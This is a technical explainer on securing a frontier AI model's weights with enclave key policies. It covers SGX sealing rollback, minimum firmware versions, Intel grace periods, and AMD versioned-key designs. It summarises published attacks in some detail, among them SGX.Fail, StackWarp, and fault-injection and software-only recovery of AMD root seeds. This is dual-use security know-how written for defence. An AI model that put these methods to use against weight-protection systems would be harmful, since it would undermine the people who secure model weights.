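Intel designed SGX so that a new release can read data sealed by an older one. Release 1.2 requests the sealing key for SVN 1, decrypts the file, then requests the key for SVN 2 and re-encrypts the data key under it. Anati and colleagues present this as a way to prevent earlier versions of the software from reading the data. It works for the new file, but the old file still contains the same data key, encrypted under the SVN 1 key.

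The operator must therefore delete the old file and every copy of it. Copies may remain in backups and disk snapshots, and a solid-state drive can retain data after software deletes it. An intruder who ever controlled the server could have saved a copy elsewhere and could put it back later. Release 1.2 can't check for this, because it can read only the files that the host provides.

The new release must also request its own SVN when it seals data. An enclave with SVN 2 can still seal data for SVN 1, and an engineer might choose this so that the operator can return to 1.1 in an outage. Anyone who can start 1.1 on that server could then read the new file too.

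The owner can also disable old files by changing OwnerEpoch. This changes every sealing key on the machine, so neither 1.1 nor 1.2 can open anything sealed before the change. Intel intended this for handing a machine to someone else, and made it reversible so that an owner can restore access when the machine comes back. An intruder who learns the old value and can set it again would also restore access. Changing OwnerEpoch on 1,000 servers is laborious because it is set in each machine's firmware. Other enclaves on the same machine also lose access to their sealed data.

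Re-sealing needs a new data key unless the operator is sure that nobody copied the old files. The operator encrypts the weights under the new key, and release 1.2 gets that key from the key service and seals it for SVN 2. An intruder who opens the old file then gets a key that can't decrypt the new copies of the weights.

In a simpler design, each enclave requests the weight key from the key service at every start instead of sealing it, so the policy applies every time. The operator then needs a very reliable key service, because a server that restarts during an outage can't get the key anywhere else. For a frontier model's weights, running a second key service seems a better way to handle outages than leaving 1,000 sealed keys on disks.

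### Replacing the keys and encrypting the weights again

Replacing the key encryption key is quick, because the key service only has to wrap the data key again. But the weights stay encrypted under the same data key, so if release 1.1 leaked that key, the intruder can still decrypt them.

Replacing the key encryption key doesn't help much if the old one leaked, because an intruder who can reach the storage may already have copied the wrapped data key and can unwrap it with the old key. Replacement is more useful against an intruder who restores an old policy. If the operator destroys the old key and gives the new one a policy that has never included release 1.1, the intruder gains nothing by restoring the old policy unless they can also restore the old key.

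To make a leaked data key useless against its own storage, the operator has to encrypt the weights again:

1. Generate a new data key inside the key service or an enclave, and wrap it with a new key encryption key.
2. Read the weights in pieces, decrypt each with the old data key, encrypt it with the new one and write it to new storage.
3. Send the new copy to the servers, and check that 1.2 can load it.
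4. Delete the old encrypted copies.
5. Destroy the old key encryption key, along with any sealed copies of the old data key.

For a hypothetical 2 TB model and a machine that re-encrypts 2 GB per second, the second step takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, per copy. Re-encrypting a separate copy for each of 1,000 servers would take that machine more than 11 days, so it makes sense to encrypt one copy and distribute it. The servers can keep answering prompts in the meantime because the weights are already in their memory.

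The second step also needs software that can read the weights. The operator might have an unencrypted original, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying it once the encrypted copy is in place. Without an original, the work has to happen inside an enclave that holds both data keys. The key policy must allow that enclave's program too, and the operator should remove its access when the work is done. If the program stays in the policy and turns out to have a flaw, it will be as useful to an intruder as 1.1.

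Speed matters if the data key has only just leaked. The key fits in a single network message, but 2 TB of weights take almost four and a half hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second. An operator that notices the theft within the first hour can cut off the transfer, re-encrypt the weights with a new key and delete the old copies before the intruder has all the weights. The operator can't be sure that deletion worked on servers the intruder controls, so it should disconnect those servers from the network first.

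Re-encryption can't help if the intruder already has the old encrypted weights and the old data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn of attackers who steal encrypted weights and keep them until they can get the key. Someone who copied the weights a year ago and finds a sealed file from 1.1 today has everything they need to decrypt them, even if the operator changed its keys in between. The old data key therefore has to stay secret long after the operator stops using it, and the operator should never reuse it for its next model.

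## Setting a minimum firmware version for processors and GPUs

All 1,000 of the hypothetical operator's servers now run release 1.3, and the key service refuses anything below SVN 2, but the weights can still leak if the firmware underneath the enclave is old. In January 2026 researchers published StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone who controls the host can use it to run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. They do this by changing the virtual machine's stack pointer, which tells the processor where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses.

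An intruder who starts release 1.3 on a server without AMD's fix can attack it with StackWarp, without needing release 1.1 or a bug in 1.3. The key service still receives a genuine attestation with an approved measurement and an SVN of 2. Only the platform version, the set of SVNs of the processor's own firmware and microcode, shows that the fix is missing. The key policy therefore needs a minimum platform version too.

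### What the platform version contains

AMD's enclaves rely on a security processor, a small separate processor inside the chip. Paradžik and colleagues list four pieces of software in the platform version, each with its own SVN: the security processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV firmware that manages protected virtual machines, and the main processor's microcode.

A fix may raise the version number of only one component. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives a minimum microcode version for StackWarp, while AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives a minimum SEV firmware version for a different flaw.

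| Processor | Microcode SVN, for StackWarp | SEV firmware SVN, for the routing flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Genoa | 0x56 | 0x1C |
| Genoa-X | 0x51 | 0x1C |
| Bergamo | 0x1B | 0x1C |
| Turin | 0x51 | 0x5 |
| Turin Dense | 0x4E | 0x5 |

A server has to meet both minimums for its own model. If the operator required microcode 0x56 everywhere, the key service would refuse a fully patched Bergamo server, and requiring 0x1B everywhere would let a Genoa server pass without the fix. AMD prints the microcode values without the "0x" prefix that marks hexadecimal numbers, but they match the last two digits of its hexadecimal microcode versions. An engineer who read Genoa's 56 as decimal would set the minimum at 0x38, which is too low.

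An AMD attestation includes the platform version more than once, and the values can differ:

- The **current version** describes the firmware that is running now.
- The **committed version** is a floor. It rises when the host's administrator commits an update, and afterwards the processor won't load older SEV firmware.
- The **reported version** determines which key signs the attestation. The administrator can set it lower than the current version.

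The reported version exists because each new platform version changes the signing key, which then needs a new certificate from AMD. An administrator can install an update and keep reporting the old version until the certificate arrives. During that time the key service may refuse a server that already has the fix.

The key policy should compare the reported version with the minimum, because the signature depends on the reported version, making it harder to forge than the other two. It seems wise to check the committed version as well. Otherwise an intruder could let release 1.3 obtain the weight key on new SEV firmware and then reload the old firmware. But the operator can't roll back a committed update, so it should try the update on a few servers first in case the new firmware is unstable.

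Intel's attestations also contain an SVN for each component. Intel publishes signed verification data that lists combinations of these numbers and gives each combination a status. Intel documents the values in its guide to Trust Authority, its service for checking attestations:

| Status | What Intel knows about the server | A sensible rule for the weight key |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | It has the latest fixes, and no known advisory applies | Accept |
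| ConfigurationNeeded | It has the latest fixes, but a hardware setting leaves a flaw open | Change the setting first |
| SWHardeningNeeded | It has the latest fixes, but the enclave's own code must close a flaw | Accept only releases with that code |
| OutOfDate | It lacks a fix | Accept only within a set limit |

Two other values mean that a setting needs to be changed and that one of the other problems is also present. The setting is often hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

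A policy that accepts only UpToDate can refuse a safe server indefinitely. Intel says its verification data can't show whether an enclave contains the necessary software mitigations, so the status stays at SWHardeningNeeded even after the operator adds them. If the operator assigns SVN 3 to release 1.4, which contains the mitigations, the policy can accept SWHardeningNeeded when the enclave's SVN is at least 3.

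The processor's attestation doesn't cover the GPU, although the weights are in the GPU's memory most of the time. NVIDIA's GPUs produce a separate attestation with measurements of the firmware and driver, which a verifier compares with the signed reference measurements that NVIDIA publishes for each version. A match proves that the GPU runs genuine software of the stated version, but an old version also matches its own reference measurements. The operator therefore needs its own list of acceptable driver and firmware versions.

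The enclave can check the GPU's attestation itself or pass it to the key service. If the list of accepted firmware versions is part of the enclave's measured code, the operator has to release a new version of the enclave every time NVIDIA fixes a flaw. The operator can avoid this by keeping the list in the key service, where updating it takes one policy edit.

### Intel's recovery process

Intel calls its response to a platform flaw a trusted computing base recovery. It works roughly like this:

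1. Intel releases the fix and raises the SVN of the affected component.
2. The server's owner installs the fix.
3. Intel publishes new verification data, in which the old SVN no longer counts as up to date.
4. During a grace period, a key service can go on using the previous data, so an unpatched server keeps its good status.
5. When the key service switches to the new data, the status of an unpatched server becomes OutOfDate.

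The second step varies. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, the August 2025 recovery required a BIOS update on fourth-generation Xeon servers. The February 2026 recovery required a new version of Intel's TDX software, which some hosts can load without a restart. For certain SGX flaws, the host can load new microcode while running, but it then has to shut down every enclave, run an instruction that updates the SVN, and restart the enclaves. Each enclave will request the weight key again, so the key service should be ready for the extra load.

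Intel introduced grace periods because an immediate change of status could cut off a large share of a service's users before they could update. In 2023 Intel normally released the new verification data six to eight weeks after it disclosed a flaw. The default delay is now 12 months.

An operator can easily get this long grace period without choosing it. When the key service requests verification data from Intel, it can set an optional parameter to `early` to get new data from the day of disclosure, or to `standard` to get it 12 months later. A request without the parameter counts as `standard`, according to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's developer forum. Intel disclosed the TDX flaws covered by the latest recovery in a bulletin on 10 February 2026. Under the default, a server without those fixes will appear up to date until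 10 February 2027.

Setting the parameter to `early` isn't always enough, because both sets of data have valid Intel signatures and in some deployments the cloud provider passes them to the verifier. Beekman (2025) warned in *Act now* that a provider could supply the older set and postpone its updates for a year without the customer noticing. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation software and advertises its own fix in the same post, but Intel's published dates confirm the 12-month gap.

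Restoring old verification data is a kind of state rollback, and the remedy is another minimum version. Intel numbers its recoveries, and since April 2025 it has published a signed list of the numbers in use. The verifier can refuse data from before recovery 21, for example. An operator can also request the data for a particular recovery, which is useful if its machines have the August fixes but not yet the February ones.

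The strictest setting has its own problems. Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that in May 2025 Intel's `early` data required a BIOS update for a flaw that a runtime microcode update should have been enough to fix. Servers with a sufficient fix therefore got a worse status than they should have, and Intel planned to correct this in August. Intel also stops giving any positive status to processors past the end of their servicing life, so an operator that uses the newest data has to replace those machines.

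### Services that went on accepting old firmware

The best evidence on what happens during a grace period comes from the SGX.Fail project, described in *SoK* by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. The researchers first measured how quickly fixes reached computers. On the SGX machines they studied, microcode loaded by the operating system couldn't raise the SVN, so owners had to wait for a BIOS update from the manufacturer. The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and identified about 5,300 cases in which an update was the first to fix one of six known SGX flaws on a device.

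HP released fixes fastest after disclosure, with a median delay of 25 days, and Lenovo slowest, with a median of 125. The median manufacturer took 52 days. These figures understate how long devices stayed vulnerable, because they leave out devices that never got a fix and the time owners took to install one. They also cover many desktop PCs and laptops, whose owners update less systematically than a data centre does.

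The researchers then attacked two services. The first, Secret Network, is a blockchain whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX enclaves. Any machine that passed attestation could join and receive the key, much as any approved enclave receives a weight key. On 9 August 2022 other researchers published ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposes data from SGX enclaves. Intel had known about it since December 2021 but didn't plan to change the status of vulnerable machines until 7 March 2023.

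Van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable server, joined the network with it and extracted the master key. They could then have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers warned the developers on 1 October, and the developers blocked all new machines three days later. Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November, but popular servers and desktops were not covered until January.

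For 56 days after the flaw became public, anyone could therefore have joined the network with a vulnerable machine. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the block were potentially vulnerable, but this doesn't count anyone who prepared a sealed copy of the key without registering. An attacker who obtained a sealed copy before the block could extract the key at any later time, so the network had to switch to a new one. The new key protected only transactions made after the switch.

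Requiring Intel's best status would not have prevented the attack, because Intel still classed the vulnerable machines as trusted. The developers reopened registration in November using a list of processor types without the flaw. The hypothetical operator should likewise be able to refuse a processor model or set a minimum version for one component without waiting for the vendor to change the status it reports.

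The second service was PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted Blu-ray discs on PCs. Its maker, CyberLink, knowingly or not, accepted machines that Intel had marked out of date. The researchers used the Foreshadow flaw, published in 2018, to extract the attestation keys from one such PC. With those keys they could sign false attestations, run CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX and obtain the disc keys. They doubted that CyberLink would change its policy, since it can't expect people to update their BIOS before watching a film. The operator of an inference fleet has less excuse for accepting out-of-date machines, because it can update its own.

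### How quickly recent fixes reached attestation

Server vendors can now deliver some fixes without a full BIOS update. AMD (2025) distinguishes platform firmware, which an administrator has to write to the server's flash memory, from microcode and SEV firmware, which the administrator can load while the server is running. But a server may have a fix before its attestation can prove that the fix is installed.

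One example is EntrySign, a flaw that let an attacker load malicious microcode on AMD processors. Google's researchers reported it in September 2024, according to Security Affairs, and AMD disclosed it in early February 2025. New microcode closed the flaw, but some servers also needed new SEV firmware to support attestation, and AMD said owners had to update the BIOS and reboot before they could attest the fix. Google withheld its technical details and tools until 5 March, according to *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* (Culafi, 2025). This gave operators about a month to update before an attack became much easier.

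For StackWarp, operators had more warning on some processors than on others:

| Processor | Platform firmware with the fix | Separate microcode update | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turin | 30 June 2025 | 14 July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Genoa | 15 December 2025 | 14 July 2025 | January 2026 |

AMD released the platform firmware for Genoa servers five months after the microcode and only about a month before disclosure. An operator that waited for the firmware also had to wait for the server's manufacturer to build it into a BIOS update and test it, which could easily have used up the remaining month. An operator that loads the microcode separately should check on one server that the reported SVN rises, since the EntrySign fix needed a reboot before it did.

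SecurityWeek reported that AMD rated StackWarp low severity, although the researchers who found it said attackers could use it to steal keys and passwords from a protected virtual machine. The low rating makes some sense for ordinary customers, because an attacker must already have privileged control of the host. But protections for a weight key are designed on the assumption that the attacker has that control, so an operator that schedules updates by the vendor's severity score would fix StackWarp too late.

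### How long to accept an out-of-date server

Trust Authority applies new verification data as soon as Intel publishes it. Intel's guide says that cloud providers need time to update their fleets, so a customer may have to accept an OutOfDate status "within well-defined limits". The guide includes sample policies for setting those limits.

One sample accepts a server if its status is good or if its platform version is less than seven months old. (A comment in the code says that both conditions must be true, but the code requires only one.) Intel dates a platform version from the recovery that certified it, so the age limit gives very different grace periods after different disclosures:

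| Server's last fixes | New flaws disclosed | Accepted until | Grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 13 December 2025 | 4 months |
| 12 August 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 days |

A standard grace period for firmware updates works as a general rule against neglected servers, but its length does not depend on how dangerous the new flaw is. For a weight key, it is better to set a separate time limit for each flaw, counted from the day of disclosure.

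Another sample policy refuses servers to which particular security advisories apply. This lets an operator treat a serious flaw more strictly than a minor one, but it depends on a complete list of advisories. In November 2024 Intel found that its verification library was omitting some advisories, so an out-of-date server might show five instead of seven. A policy that refused only the two missing ones would have accepted the server. The status was still correct, and Intel fixed the library a year later. It is therefore safer to check advisories in addition to the status or the SVNs than instead of them.

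The invented operator might use limits like these:

| What the flaw allows | Limit after disclosure |
|---|---|
| The host's administrator can read enclave memory or run code in it, and an exploit is public | None: shut down unpatched servers |
| The same, but no exploit is public | 7 days, for servers already in the fleet |
| The administrator can crash an enclave but not read its data | 30 days |

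The administrator can already stop an enclave at will, so a flaw that only crashes one adds little risk. The seven-day limit balances the risk of theft against the time a BIOS update takes. It should be shorter where a customer or a cloud provider controls the hosts, because more people outside the operator's control could use the flaw. If someone publishes an exploit on day 4, the stricter limit applies from that day.

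### Raising the minimum with 400 servers patched

Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw that lets the host's administrator read enclave memory. No exploit is public, and the fix requires a BIOS update and a reboot. After three days, the operator has updated 400 of its 1,000 servers, or about 133 a day. It needs 700 servers to meet peak demand.

If the operator raises the minimum platform version now, the key service will refuse the 600 servers that are still unpatched. Each will keep working until it restarts, as with a release removed too early. If 1% of the unpatched servers crash on an average day, the operator will lose about 14 before it finishes the updates four and a half days later, but a power cut could disable hundreds at once.

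The 600 running servers still have the weights in memory, and an intruder who controls one of those hosts can use the flaw to read them. To remove that risk, the operator has to shut all 600 down, which leaves it 300 servers short of demand.

It could instead raise the minimum in stages:

| Day | Servers patched | Who may still use the old platform version | Servers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any server in the fleet, but nothing older than its present version | 0 |
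| 3 | 400 | Only the 600 unpatched servers, by chip identifier | 0 |
| 6 | 800 | Nobody | 200 |
| 8 | 1,000 | Nobody | 0 |

The first stage prevents an intruder from installing even older firmware with more flaws. The second prevents the intruder from returning a patched server to the old version and then requesting the key. By day 6 the operator has 800 patched servers, 100 more than it needs to meet demand, so it can shut down the remaining 200 and finish updating them without the weights in memory. This meets the seven-day limit, although the whole fleet isn't patched until day 8.

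Until day 6, however, an attacker can still steal the weights through a single unpatched server. If the operator can't accept that risk, it can divide the fleet into two pools on day 3. The 400 patched servers continue to run the frontier model. The other 600 restart with a less valuable model and move to the first pool as the operator updates them. The less valuable model's weights have a different key and a looser key policy. Users of the frontier model will notice the reduced capacity, because it needs 700 servers.

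Separate pools protect the frontier model only if the unpatched pool never receives that model's key. If both pools ran the same weights, an intruder would attack the unpatched one. The restart on day 3 also matters because it clears the frontier weights from the memory of the 600 servers, but it can't undo a theft in the first three days. A second pool also works well as a permanent place for servers whose manufacturer is months late with a BIOS update, or whose processors no longer get fixes.

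## Whether old processor firmware can pass for new

A minimum platform version protects the weight key only if the version in the attestation is true. The hypothetical operator's key service can't inspect a server's firmware, so it relies on the version number that the firmware puts in the attestation. Suppose an intruder loads old AMD firmware and uses a known flaw to take over the security processor, the part of the chip that signs attestations. The intruder can then write the newest version number into the attestation, and only the signing key can still show that the firmware is old.

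### One key for the life of the chip

In AMD's first design, each processor had a single signing key, which stayed the same whatever firmware the processor ran. The security processor computed this key from a secret in the chip's fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. AMD issued a certificate for the matching public key.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found a flaw in the firmware of AMD's Naples server processors. The flaw was in the code that checks signatures on other firmware, and it allowed them to load firmware of their own. AMD had already released a fixed version, but the processors would load any version AMD had ever signed, so the researchers could reinstall the flawed one. They extracted the private signing keys of three processors and confirmed them against AMD's certificates.

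Installing the fixed firmware afterwards didn't make a stolen key useless, because old and new firmware used the same key. Anyone who had the key could sign an attestation for any firmware version, even on a computer without enclave hardware. An attacker with a key from any affected processor could also pose as a legitimate destination for a protected virtual machine and read its memory when it was moved there, even if the original host had no flaw.

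AMD could have stopped further rollbacks by changing a fuse setting so that processors rejected everything signed with the old firmware key. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. The change would not have been enough, because the signing keys that attackers had already extracted would have stayed valid.

A proposed fix is to compute the signing key from the firmware's version numbers as well as the chip's secret, and to state those versions in AMD's certificate. A key extracted through old firmware would then be valid only for attestations about old firmware.

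### A key for each version

AMD introduced a design of this kind with SEV-SNP, which first appeared in its Milan processors. The new signing key is called the versioned chip endorsement key. This key is easiest to explain for a processor with only one piece of firmware.

The fuses hold a secret called the root seed. When the processor starts, it runs code from a read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. This code reads the SVN in the firmware's signed header and hashes the root seed a number of times that depends on the SVN:

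```text
seed for SVN s = root seed, hashed 255 - s times
```

The start-up code passes the result to the firmware, which uses it to compute its signing key. The code also blocks reads of the root seed until the next power cycle.

| Firmware SVN | Hashes applied to the root seed |
|---|---|
| 255 | 0 |
| 6 | 249 |
| 4 | 251 |

Firmware at SVN 6 can compute the seed for SVN 4 by hashing its own seed twice. To get the seed for SVN 6, firmware at SVN 4 would have to invert the hash function, SHA-384, twice, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. An intruder who takes over firmware at SVN 4 can therefore sign as SVN 4 or lower, but not as SVN 6.

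AMD lets newer firmware compute older keys so that an updated server can keep reporting its old version until the new certificate arrives.

A server with firmware newer than SVN 4 can also sign with the key for SVN 4, so a signature with that key doesn't prove that the server runs exactly SVN 4. This is harmless for a key policy, which only requires the firmware to be at least as new as the minimum. The signature proves this if the root seed is secret.

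### Why the version has to come from the certificate

The intruder at SVN 4 can still write a 6 into the attestation and sign it with the key for SVN 4. AMD's certificate for that key is genuine, so the signature check succeeds. If the key service then reads the version from the attestation, it gets 6 and releases the weight key. The hash chain still prevents the intruder from deriving the key for SVN 6, but this doesn't protect the weight key if the key service doesn't check which SVN the signing key belongs to.

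AMD issues a separate certificate for each processor at each platform version. The key service should take the version from the certificate, compare it with its minimum, and refuse the request if the attestation reports a different version. It can also ask AMD's key server for this processor's certificate at the version the attestation claims. The certificate for SVN 6 contains a different public key, so the intruder's signature fails verification. It is easy to trust the attestation's version without either check, and auditors found this mistake in a WhatsApp service discussed in a later section.

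A real platform version contains several SVNs, and the processor extends the chain for each in turn. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, determined how it does this by reverse engineering a Milan processor. The processor first hashes the root seed according to the boot loader's SVN. It then hashes the result once more, with a fixed prefix, to get the starting point for the next component's chain. The SEV firmware comes later and the microcode last.

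This order matters to anyone writing a key policy, because someone who controls an old boot loader has the starting point for all the later chains and can compute a valid key for any SVN of the SEV firmware and microcode, including 255. Buhren and Krachenfels don't consider this a vulnerability, because the boot loader's own SVN is still low and anyone who checks it will notice.

A policy may not check the boot loader's SVN. Suppose the operator wants to exclude servers without the StackWarp fix and sets a minimum SVN only for microcode. An intruder with a vulnerable old boot loader can sign an attestation report that lists the required microcode SVN, and AMD's certificate for the signing key is genuine. The policy needs a minimum SVN for every component, even when the latest fix changed only one of them.

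### Two attacks on the root seed

Anyone who has the root seed can compute the signing key for every version. Researchers have obtained the seed in two ways, neither of which involved inverting the hash.

In a fault injection attack, Buhren and Krachenfels attached a microcontroller costing about $30 to a server's motherboard and used it to briefly lower the security processor's voltage during start-up. This made the processor accept firmware that they had signed themselves. They gave this firmware SVN 255. The start-up code doesn't hash the root seed for that number, so the firmware received the seed itself.

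The attack worked on one processor each from the Zen 1 (Naples), Zen 2 (Rome) and Zen 3 (Milan) generations. Once the researchers had found the right timing, the attack took an average of 13.5 minutes to succeed on the Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on the Zen 3. They derived the signing keys from the Zen 3 processor for all possible combinations of versions.

The design assumed that only AMD could assign an SVN to firmware. Only AMD's signature links the number to the code, and the attack bypassed the signature check.

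An attacker can buy a processor, extract its root seed at home and use the seed to sign attestations for a key service anywhere in the world. Confidential computing generally doesn't claim to resist physical attacks, and a guarded data centre makes this one difficult to carry out on the operator's own servers. But RAND's condition that the enclave must have physical protection doesn't stop an attacker who uses their own processor, because they never go near the enclave.

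*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), a preprint from May, describes an attack on Milan that needs no physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the flash memory that holds its firmware, which many servers allow through the remote management interface. The usual threat model for enclaves assumes that an attacker has both.

The attack combines two flaws. The first, in how Milan's start-up code loads encrypted firmware, lets an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD disclosed this flaw in 2021 without giving technical details. AMD can't correct the start-up code, and Milan has no mechanism that refuses an old boot loader, so an attacker can always go back to a vulnerable one.

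AMD's 2021 response relied on the hash chain. According to Shen and Qin, the company stopped shipping encrypted firmware and raised the boot loader's SVN. At that stage the versioned key worked as designed, and an attacker who loaded the old boot loader received only the seed for the lowest SVN and could not sign as a newer version.

The second flaw undid this protection, which relied on code running on old firmware being unable to recover the root seed. AMD had blocked the security processor's firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use write access to recover the seed on Milan.

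| Generation | Signing key | Fault injection (2021) | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1, Naples | Fixed | Demonstrated | Demonstrated in 2019, through old firmware |
| Zen 2, Rome | Fixed | Demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
| Zen 3, Milan | One per version | Demonstrated | Demonstrated in 2026 |
| Zen 4 and 5, including Genoa and Turin | One per version | Not tested | Loader flaw absent, fuse flaw not tested |

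On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the start-up code also checks a hash of the decrypted firmware, which fixes the loader flaw. Shen and Qin tested the fuse flaw only on Milan. Even if newer processors also have the fuse flaw, an attacker would need another way to run code on the security processor.

### What an attacker can do with a root seed

Someone with a root seed no longer needs old firmware or an enclave. They can write an attestation on an ordinary laptop, giving the measurement of release 1.3, an enclave SVN of 2 and the newest platform version. They add their own temporary public key and sign the attestation with an AMD-certified key. The key service then encrypts the data key under the attacker's public key and sends it to them.

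An attacker who has the root seed can defeat every check in the key policy that depends on the attestation's contents. An exact list of measurements doesn't help, because the attacker can copy an approved measurement, and neither does a nonce, because the attacker can sign a fresh one. Raising the minimum platform version doesn't help either. For the routing flaw mentioned in the previous section, AMD tells customers to require an SEV firmware SVN of at least 0x1D on Milan, but the attacker can sign as 0x1D as easily as 0x1C. Shen and Qin note that an attacker could even sign for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet.

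The operator can't repair the processor. Changing the root seed would mean changing the processor's fuses, and a firmware update doesn't help because the attacker can also compute the new version's key. A Milan processor with an exposed seed is in much the same position as a Naples processor with a stolen fixed key.

### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported the loader attack to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the fuse attack on 8 April. AMD replied about the fuse attack on 29 April. Shen and Qin quote AMD as saying that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because an attacker first has to use the loader attack, which relies on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

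The fuse attack does depend on first breaking old firmware, as the researchers confirmed to AMD, but that is a weak reason to do nothing. AMD introduced versioned keys so that a server could be trusted again after someone had broken its old firmware, so the design has to withstand attacks that begin that way. AMD's fix for the loader flaw also depended on attackers being unable to reach the root seed, and the fuse attack lets them reach it.

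On a more sympathetic reading, AMD may have been unable to do anything useful about processors it had already sold. Nobody can rewrite the start-up code in those processors, and it isn't clear that firmware could block writes to the fuses when the attacker chooses which firmware to load. AMD could still have warned customers that a minimum version no longer protects them on Milan.

AMD's later bulletins don't contain that warning. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) covers the loader attack but doesn't mention the fuses or the root seed. It describes the attack as a legacy one that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. The attack doesn't work on modern firmware, but an attacker who controls the host can replace that firmware with the old version.

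AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), from 11 August, also credits Shen. It says an attacker with physical access might be able to run code on the security processors of Milan, Genoa and Turin servers, and it places such attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It appears to concern a separate problem, because AMD had released the main fixes by December 2025, before Shen and Qin reported the loader attack. This bulletin doesn't mention the root seed either.

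According to the August bulletin, the fix didn't raise the boot loader's SVN on Milan, so a minimum SVN can't separate fixed boot loaders from unfixed ones. The key policy also has to check a separate bit in the attestation's platform information that shows whether the fix is present. But fixed and unfixed boot loaders with the same SVN receive the same seed, so someone who took over the unfixed firmware could presumably set the bit and sign with the same key. The bit is useful for finding servers that an honest administrator forgot to update, but it is weaker evidence against an attacker than a higher SVN would be.

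The work on the software-only attack is still a preprint, and no independent team seems to have published a replication. But Shen and Qin have published the code for the complete attack, so others can check it, and their account of the hash chain agrees with the one that Buhren and Krachenfels reached five years earlier by a different method. AMD, as quoted, disputes the need for action but not that the attack works. It would be unwise for a key service to wait for a replication, because wrongly trusting Milan may let the weights be stolen, while wrongly excluding it only loses some capacity.

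### Excluding a generation or listing chips

A minimum version can't protect a processor if someone else has its root seed. The operator can instead either refuse the whole generation or accept only particular processors.

The key service must again rely on the certificate to refuse a whole generation of processors. An attacker who forges an attestation with a Milan key can write that the processor is a Genoa. But Buhren and Krachenfels note that AMD has a separate root key for each generation, and every signing certificate leads back to one of them. If the key service doesn't trust the root key for Milan, it refuses everything that Milan processors sign, including attestations that list the processor as a Genoa.

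The exclusion must also cover the alternative signing keys that cloud providers can load into AMD processors. The processor's versioned key protects the channel used to load such a key, so according to Shen and Qin the loaded key has only the same security guarantees as the versioned key.

The operator can record the chip identifier of each server it installs and have the key service refuse all other chips. AMD certifies each signing key for one chip, so an attacker who buys a processor and extracts its seed can only sign as that processor, which isn't on the list. This blocks the cheapest use of the 2021 attack. The operator can also check the key service's old logs against the list. If the service released the weight key to a chip the operator never owned, someone probably used a forged attestation.

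A list is much less useful against the software-only attack, because the intruder may already control one of the operator's own servers. If that server has a Milan processor, the intruder can extract its root seed and forge attestations with an identifier that is on the list. Anyone who controlled the server before the operator got it, such as a previous owner, could also have extracted the seed and kept a copy, which stays valid for the life of the chip. To trust a listed Milan processor, the operator has to trust everyone who has ever controlled its host, and enclaves are supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

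For a frontier model's weight key, the operator should therefore exclude Milan, and use the list for the generations that remain. The rule might look like this sketch:

```text
accept only if
    AMD's certificate leads back to the Genoa or Turin root key
    and the certified key belongs to a chip on the fleet list
    and every SVN in the certificate meets the minimum for that model
    and the attestation reports the same SVNs as the certificate
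```

The list is worth having for Genoa and Turin even though nobody has shown that their root seeds can leak. AMD conceded in its August bulletin that someone with physical access might run code on unfixed versions of both. If their fuses also have Milan's flaw, an attacker could perhaps combine the two flaws on a processor they had bought. If the list were already in place, the key service would refuse that processor from the first day.

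Suppose 120 of the operator's 1,000 servers have Milan processors. The other 880 are more than the 700 it needs at peak, so it can restart the 120 in the separate pool that runs the less valuable model, and then remove the Milan root key from the frontier model's policy.

Smaller operators, and those that rent servers from a cloud provider, may find this harder. A provider may move a virtual machine between hosts, so the customer has no stable list of chips. The customer can still exclude the Milan generation if the provider offers a server type that never runs on it.

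### Changes to future processors

The researchers propose several changes to the hardware, most of which can only appear in new processors.

| Change | What it would prevent | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detect voltage drops, or repeat security checks during start-up | Many fault-injection attacks | Extra circuits or slower start-up, and some faults may still get through |
| Block writes to the root seed's fuses | Recovering the seed by writing to them | No protection against fault injection |
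| Include the firmware signer's public key in the calculation | Attackers obtaining AMD-certified keys for firmware they signed themselves | No protection if the root seed itself leaks |
| Derive the key from the firmware's content | The same, and a false SVN on altered firmware | A new key for every update, and no signing with older keys |

The second change closes the flaw that Shen and Qin used, with little apparent downside. The fuses already have an error-checking mechanism that could limit how many bits an attacker can alter, but Shen and Qin found it switched off for the root seed. They also recommend removing an undocumented feature that lets a processor accept a different root key for firmware, because one of their two methods depends on it.

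The first change is harder to get right. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that a circuit designed to detect voltage drops may miss some of them, and that attackers can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses. They suggest checking important conditions twice in the start-up code, which protects against more kinds of fault but slows the code.

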